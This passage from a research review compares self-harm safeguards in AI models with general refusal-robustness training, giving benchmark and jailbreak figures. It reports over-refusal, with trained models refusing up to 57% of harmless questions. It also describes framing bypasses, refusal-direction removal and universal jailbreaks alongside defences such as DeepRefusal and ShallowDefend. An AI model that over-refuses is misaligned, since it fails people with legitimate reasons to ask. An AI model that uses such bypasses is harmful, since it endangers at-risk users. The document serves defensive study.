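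But the losses were partial. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in simulated conversations, still well above GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.816, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Sol. Targeted tests revealed the regressions. Fable 5 responded safely to 99.34% of single messages that posed a potential risk, even without a system prompt, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen little reason to worry. Self-harm safeguards can still be worth building, but they seem to need fresh testing with every model, much as other software does after an update.

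A more serious weakness is that the companies write these tests, choose the graders and decide what to publish. Their scores also measure different things. OpenAI's simulated conversations give a rate per message, while Anthropic counts a conversation as a success only if the model behaves well throughout. If 5% of a model's messages were bad, independently of one another, it would score 95% by OpenAI's method but only about 60% by Anthropic's in ten-reply conversations. The outside evaluations by Transluce and by Stamatis and colleagues also found newer models safer in most respects, which makes the companies' general claims somewhat more credible.

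None of these company scores comes from comparing the same conversation with and without a benign purpose, so they don't isolate the effect of framing. The closest evidence is still the before-and-after test by Stamatis and colleagues, in which a stated purpose affected GPT-5 and Gemini less on self-harm than on related subjects, possibly because of targeted training.

Many of the fixes, such as filters, banners, system prompts and safety summaries, are also outside the trained model. They are quicker to change than a model's training, and a framing that gets past the model may not get past a separate classifier. But they protect only the products that include them. A company that builds a companion app on Claude through the API doesn't automatically get the Claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic encourages such companies to write comparable instructions, and those that don't may get results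 closer to Fable 5's 58% than its 96%.

Even on Claude.ai, the 96% figure may be too high. Anthropic revised the system prompt after its reviewers identified particular faults, so a test for the same faults will tend to favour the revised version. Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs found no general advantage for the apps, though it covered several companies' products and a wider range of behaviour. An outside test of the same Claude model with and without its system prompt would be valuable.

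A safeguard designed for self-harm can also be extended to other subjects. OpenAI developed safety summaries for self-harm and harm to others, and may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. In all of these subjects, a safeguard needs to keep track of earlier warning signs when a later request looks innocent, though the right response to the person asking differs.

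## The case for general robustness work

The main argument for general robustness work is that fixing self-harm refusals alone may leave the underlying weakness in place. Safeguards for self-harm mostly leave a model's other refusals unchanged. If a single weakness in refusal training lets users bypass refusals about self-harm, weapons and fraud by stating a new purpose, the model could still fail on another subject, or on self-harm with a framing that nobody has tested.

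The case for general robustness work depends on the premise that refusals on different subjects share one weakness. They do seem to share some of the same internal mechanism. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues computed a refusal direction without using any self-harm requests, and it still controlled one model's refusals of posts about self-harm. But even if a model uses the same internal signal for all its refusals, it could have learned to activate that signal far more reliably for some subjects than for others.

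### Comparing subjects

If the weakness is common to all subjects, the same attacks should do similar damage to each. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AILuminate Security* for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent 1,200 requests in 12 hazard categories to 39 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They then repeated the requests using various known jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and an automated judge marked each reply safe or unsafe. The last column below is the fall in the rate of safe replies divided by the original rate.

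| Subject | Safe replies, plain requests | Safe replies, under attack | Share of safe replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9% | 58.7% | 21% |
| Violent crimes | 75.2% | 55.9% | 26% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9% | 56.4% | 29% |
| Hate | 88.9% | 63.2% | 29% |
| Sexual content | 59.3% | 52.9% | 11% |
| All 12 categories | 79.9% | 60.1% | 25% |

The categories ranged from 59% to 89% safe on plain requests and from 53% to 66% under attack. The attacks removed much of the difference between subjects, which is roughly what we would expect if the categories shared a weakness. Self-harm's safety rate fell slightly less than average, but it started as the second-lowest.

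An average over 39 models can hide differences between them, though. If half were weak on self-harm and the other half on weapons, the averages would still look even. Goel, Parrish and colleagues also kept the attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them resembles a claim to be doing research. In a smaller test of five models that combined text with images, self-harm started as the safest category (93%) but had the largest fall (30 points), so its position depends heavily on the test. The underlying benchmark also uses artificial single prompts and doesn't test sustained conversations, as MLCommons acknowledges in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

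The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much larger differences within a single model. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and record how long they take to find. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the same model took far longer to break on biological misuse than on other subjects in tests from 2024 and 2025. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes such a gap, with jailbreaks taking about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

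AISI attributes such differences mostly to effort. Some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, may cover only one category. Greater general ability doesn't seem to help much. In data from a public attack competition, it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because blocking them stops few legitimate requests. By that reasoning, self-harm is harder to defend, because many researchers, relatives and novelists have good reasons to ask about it.

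The two sets of results are compatible, because trained refusals may be about equally weak on most subjects while biology has extra protection around the model. This gives the premise some support but weakens the conclusion, because a developer evidently made attacks on one subject take about 30 times as long without fixing the others.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. OpenAI's October 2025 update targeted mental health, but failures on known jailbreaks also fell by 33% to 45% in four groups of subjects that didn't include self-harm. Either the effects of the targeted training spread to other subjects, or the update also included general safety work. By contrast, *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared categories of mental health crisis and found that every model gave the most harmful or inappropriate responses on self-harm, followed by suicidal ideation. A weakness common to all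 refusals wouldn't explain why models did worse on self-harm than on closely related categories.

A training experiment would more directly test the premise that self-harm bypasses share a cause with bypasses on other topics than any of the evidence above. Researchers could train one copy of a model on reframed requests about self-harm and another on the same number of reframed requests about other topics, then test both on self-harm requests with and without a stated purpose. If the second copy improved nearly as much as the first, a common cause would be the best explanation. None of the remedies described below has been tested this way.

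### Practice at recovering

Qi and colleagues tried to give a model the practice that ordinary training lacks. They started with a version of Llama-2-7B that already had refusal training, and wrote 256 examples that each contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model had to refuse straight after the request. Otherwise it had to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. The quantity that training minimises is:

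loss = 0.2 × [−log π(refusal | request, first k tokens of harmful answer)] + 0.8 × [−log π(original answer | ordinary request)]

The second term trains the model to reproduce its old answers to ordinary requests, so that it stays useful. This mostly worked. The model's win rate against a reference model on everyday instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The training cut the rate of harmful replies from 42.1% to 2.8% when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when they supplied forty. For attacks that change the settings for picking tokens, the rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same set of requests. The training was least effective against attacks that add machine-optimised text to the request, where the rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Those attacks work through the request, as framing bypasses do. The tests used general harmful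 requests with no separate result for self-harm, and the attacks didn't involve a change of purpose over several turns.

Their second remedy protects the opening of a reply when someone trains the model further. It multiplies the push that each token gets from further training by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + Rᵝ)

R is how many times more probable the token has become since this further training began, and β sets how strictly the method limits changes to the token's probability. The weight starts at 1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times more probable, its weight is about 0.02 if it is one of the second to fifth tokens and 0.89 if it comes later. The model can therefore learn new content while its first words stay close to the original.

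Further training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9% without the limit, and to 4.6% with it. Training on a harmless task, summarising dialogue, raised the rate to 23.4% without the limit and 3.2% with it, and the limit made the summaries only slightly worse. The limit doesn't stop a framing bypass, which involves no retraining. But it matters to a company that adapts an open model for a companion app, because customising the model could unintentionally weaken its refusals.

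### Refusing without the refusal signal

Training a model to recover from a bad start might help only when a response starts badly. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Beyond Surface Alignment* when they compared such training with their own method, DeepRefusal.

DeepRefusal begins by finding the model's refusal direction, in the same way as Arditi and colleagues. During training, it then removes that direction from the model's activations at random places:

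h′ = h − (r · h) r

Here h is the activation and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, and so does each token within a selected layer, so about a quarter of the activations lose the refusal signal at any time. The model must still produce the refusal, in some examples after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Because the signal may be missing, the model has to learn to rebuild it or to refuse in some other way.

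Xie and colleagues applied this to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The first five rows show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and over-refusal is the percentage of 200 harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model refused.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training on bad starts | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
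| Templates written by people | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Requests disguised as code | 87.1% | 58.8% | 46.7% | 0.2% |
| Machine-optimised text | 24.0% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% |
| Refusal signal removed | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 86.8% | 82.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Over-refusal | – | 39.5% | 20.0% | 29.0% |

Training on bad starts solved the problem it was designed for but left three of the others largely unsolved. It also led to much less over-refusal than ordinary refusal training on this model, though on Gemma it led to more (28.5% versus 20.0%). DeepRefusal did far better on every measure. This supports the idea that one change to training can address several kinds of failure, including some that were not in the training data.

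It did not work everywhere. On a Mistral model, requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%. On Llama 2, removing the refusal signal still worked 36.9% of the time. How much of the signal is removed also matters a lot. When Xie and colleagues removed it at every layer and token, Llama 3 refused 49.5% of the harmless questions. The 29.0% in the table may be too favorable, because the training data included other questions from the two collections used for the test.

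A less obvious drawback is that the models became worse at conversation. Llama 3's score on a standard test of conversational quality fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, and the other three models' scores also fell. For someone in distress, that loss would outweigh the benefit, because they need a model that can talk as well as refuse.

Xie and colleagues tested general harmful requests and reported no separate results for self-harm or for conversations whose purpose changes partway through. The benefit may still carry over, because Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions vary less between topics than harm directions do. But DeepRefusal, like HARC, would probably help most when a framing suppresses the refusal but leaves the model's recognition of danger intact.

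### Reasoning about a policy

Besides strengthening refusals, developers can make a model more robust with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to recall a written policy and apply it before answering. The method isn't specific to any subject, so a developer can use it with a policy on self-harm as easily as with one on weapons. AISI lists it among the reasons for recent progress against biological misuse, along with real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Because the safeguards arrived together, that result can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed, and it doesn't measure resistance to self-harm jailbreaks.

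How well the method prevents framing bypasses depends on the policy. A model that reasons carefully about a user's stated purpose still needs a rule for what to do when the user gives that purpose after disclosing that they are at risk. OpenAI's published section on self-harm doesn't include one, so adding it might help as much as better reasoning would.

Safe completion, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays safe, is another general method. Yuan and colleagues tested it on two pairs of models. One pair resembled o4-mini and differed only in their method of safety training. The other was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways. Safe completion improved safety, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and the remaining failures were less severe. The patterns were similar in both pairs, so GPT-5's greater ability is unlikely to explain them. Safe completion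 also made the models more helpful, so this general remedy need not increase over-refusal.

In tests by Stamatis and colleagues, stating a benign purpose affected GPT-5's responses more on eating disorders than on self-harm. A general method may therefore protect some subjects less than others and need extra work on those, though the grader may instead have had clearer standards for self-harm.

### Deciding before answering

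Qi and colleagues treat the importance of a reply's first words as a flaw to repair, while *ShallowDefend* describes a method that exploits it. At every turn, the model first writes a short assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes a decision to comply or refuse, followed by the reply. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, the decision influences the whole reply.

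Training uses reinforcement learning on whole conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless. In the simpler version, the reward is 1 if the decision in the final turn matches the conversation's label and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the reply. A second version uses a classifier to score the reply and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

The researchers trained two models on five families of multi-turn attack and tested them on five benchmarks, one of which is shown in the column for human testers. Over-refusal is the rate at which the models refused questions from two harmless sets.

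| Model and reward | Safe replies, average | Safe replies, human testers | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, classifier | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
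| Qwen3-8B, classifier | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

The safety gains are large, but over-refusal on XSTest at least doubled in all four trained models. On the second set, they refused between 43% and 57% of harmless questions.

Most of the protection comes from the explicit decision. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, Llama did worse against human testers than the original model. A short span near the start of a reply can protect a model well if it depends on a judgement about the whole conversation, which complicates the idea that safety training should always go deeper.

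These tests are multi-turn, so they are more relevant to framing bypasses than most. But they cover harmful requests in general, and their attacks follow fixed scripts that don't adapt to the model. The attacker also hides a harmful aim behind innocent messages, whereas Schoene and Canca's simulated user states the danger first and relabels it later. The rule-based reward suits self-harm poorly as well. It leaves out safe redirection because including it would give a harmful conversation two acceptable decisions, yet redirection is often what someone in distress needs.

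### Rewarding safety reasoning

*SAVeR²* grades the reasoning as well as the answer. For a harmful request, the reward adds up four scores from an AI grader:

reward = safety reasoning + harmlessness + consistency + usefulness

The first score measures whether the model checked the request for danger. The others measure whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether they are consistent with each other, and whether the refusal offers constructive advice.

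Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics or coding, so the method also adjusts the direction of each training step. If g is the gradient for safety and m the gradient for general reasoning, it replaces g with:

g′ = g − [min(0, g · m) / |m|²] × m

If the two gradients don't conflict, g · m is zero or more and g stays the same. But if g is (1, −1) and m is (0, 1), then g · m is −1 and g′ is (1, 0), which keeps the part of the safety step that doesn't harm reasoning.

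The researchers tested reasoning models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. On persuasively reworded requests, probably the closest category to a framing bypass, safe replies rose from 49.8% to 99.7%. However, the original model gave safe replies to only 52.1% of the plain versions, so it was weak even without the persuasion. The benchmarks use general harmful requests, not conversations in which someone discloses a risk and then changes the stated purpose of the request.

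In the largest model, safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while the score for safe reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0. The original model evidently gave many safe answers without reasoning well about the danger, as one would expect if it relied partly on surface cues.

Over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model at first rose from 4.7% to 47.7% of harmless requests. Adding rewards for recognising and answering harmless requests cut this to 22.3%, while safety on two benchmarks fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. This is a good trade-off, but the model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it did originally.

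### What stronger refusals leave undecided

Someone in distress who mentions an essay or a story may not be trying to attack the model, so making it more resistant to attackers might do little to protect them. GPT-6 Sol's results suggest this, since it resisted attacks much better but showed no clear improvement in self-harm conversations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, ranks leading models by what it would cost an attacker to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That measure is sensible for those subjects, but it doesn't show whether a person in crisis would get a dangerous answer after asking a second time.

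Most of these tests also give a curt refusal the top score. *PsychoSafe* (2026) sets a higher standard for suicide and self-harm: a refusal should calm the situation, refer the person to crisis support and encourage them to seek help. *SAVeR²* comes closest to this standard among the remedies with published training details because it rewards useful advice, though its grader is not a clinician.

Making refusals deeper also doesn't teach a model when to refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that existing safety methods for reasoning models address broad categories of harm, and treats the boundary within a topic as a different problem. For self-harm, that boundary separates an overview of prevention research from information that could contribute to a death, and it may move when the user discloses a risk. If a model refuses safe requests, making its refusals more persistent will fail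 more people who have good reasons to ask. The over-refusal figures suggest that this is a real problem.

No method stops every attack. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and even the best version of Llama in *ShallowDefend* gave unsafe replies to 29% of human testers' attacks. Incomplete protection matters less for self-harm than for weapons, since someone at risk may ask only once or twice.

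### Training a model to read context

Supporters of general work can answer that robustness doesn't require stronger refusals. A model could learn, across many subjects, to interpret a later request in light of an earlier statement. A user who describes a plan to hurt someone else and then asks an ordinary-looking question presents much the same problem as one who first discloses a risk to themselves.

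OpenAI's May 2026 updates are the best evidence for general robustness work, because they covered both self-harm and harm to others. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for self-harm and 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others. One approach evidently helped with both subjects, though unevenly. These results don't show that the improvement would transfer to a subject left out of training, since OpenAI worked on both.

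OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. If they work there too, reading context would look like a general skill that developers happened to build first for self-harm. Developers would still need subject experts to decide which earlier remarks should count, for how long, and how the model should respond.
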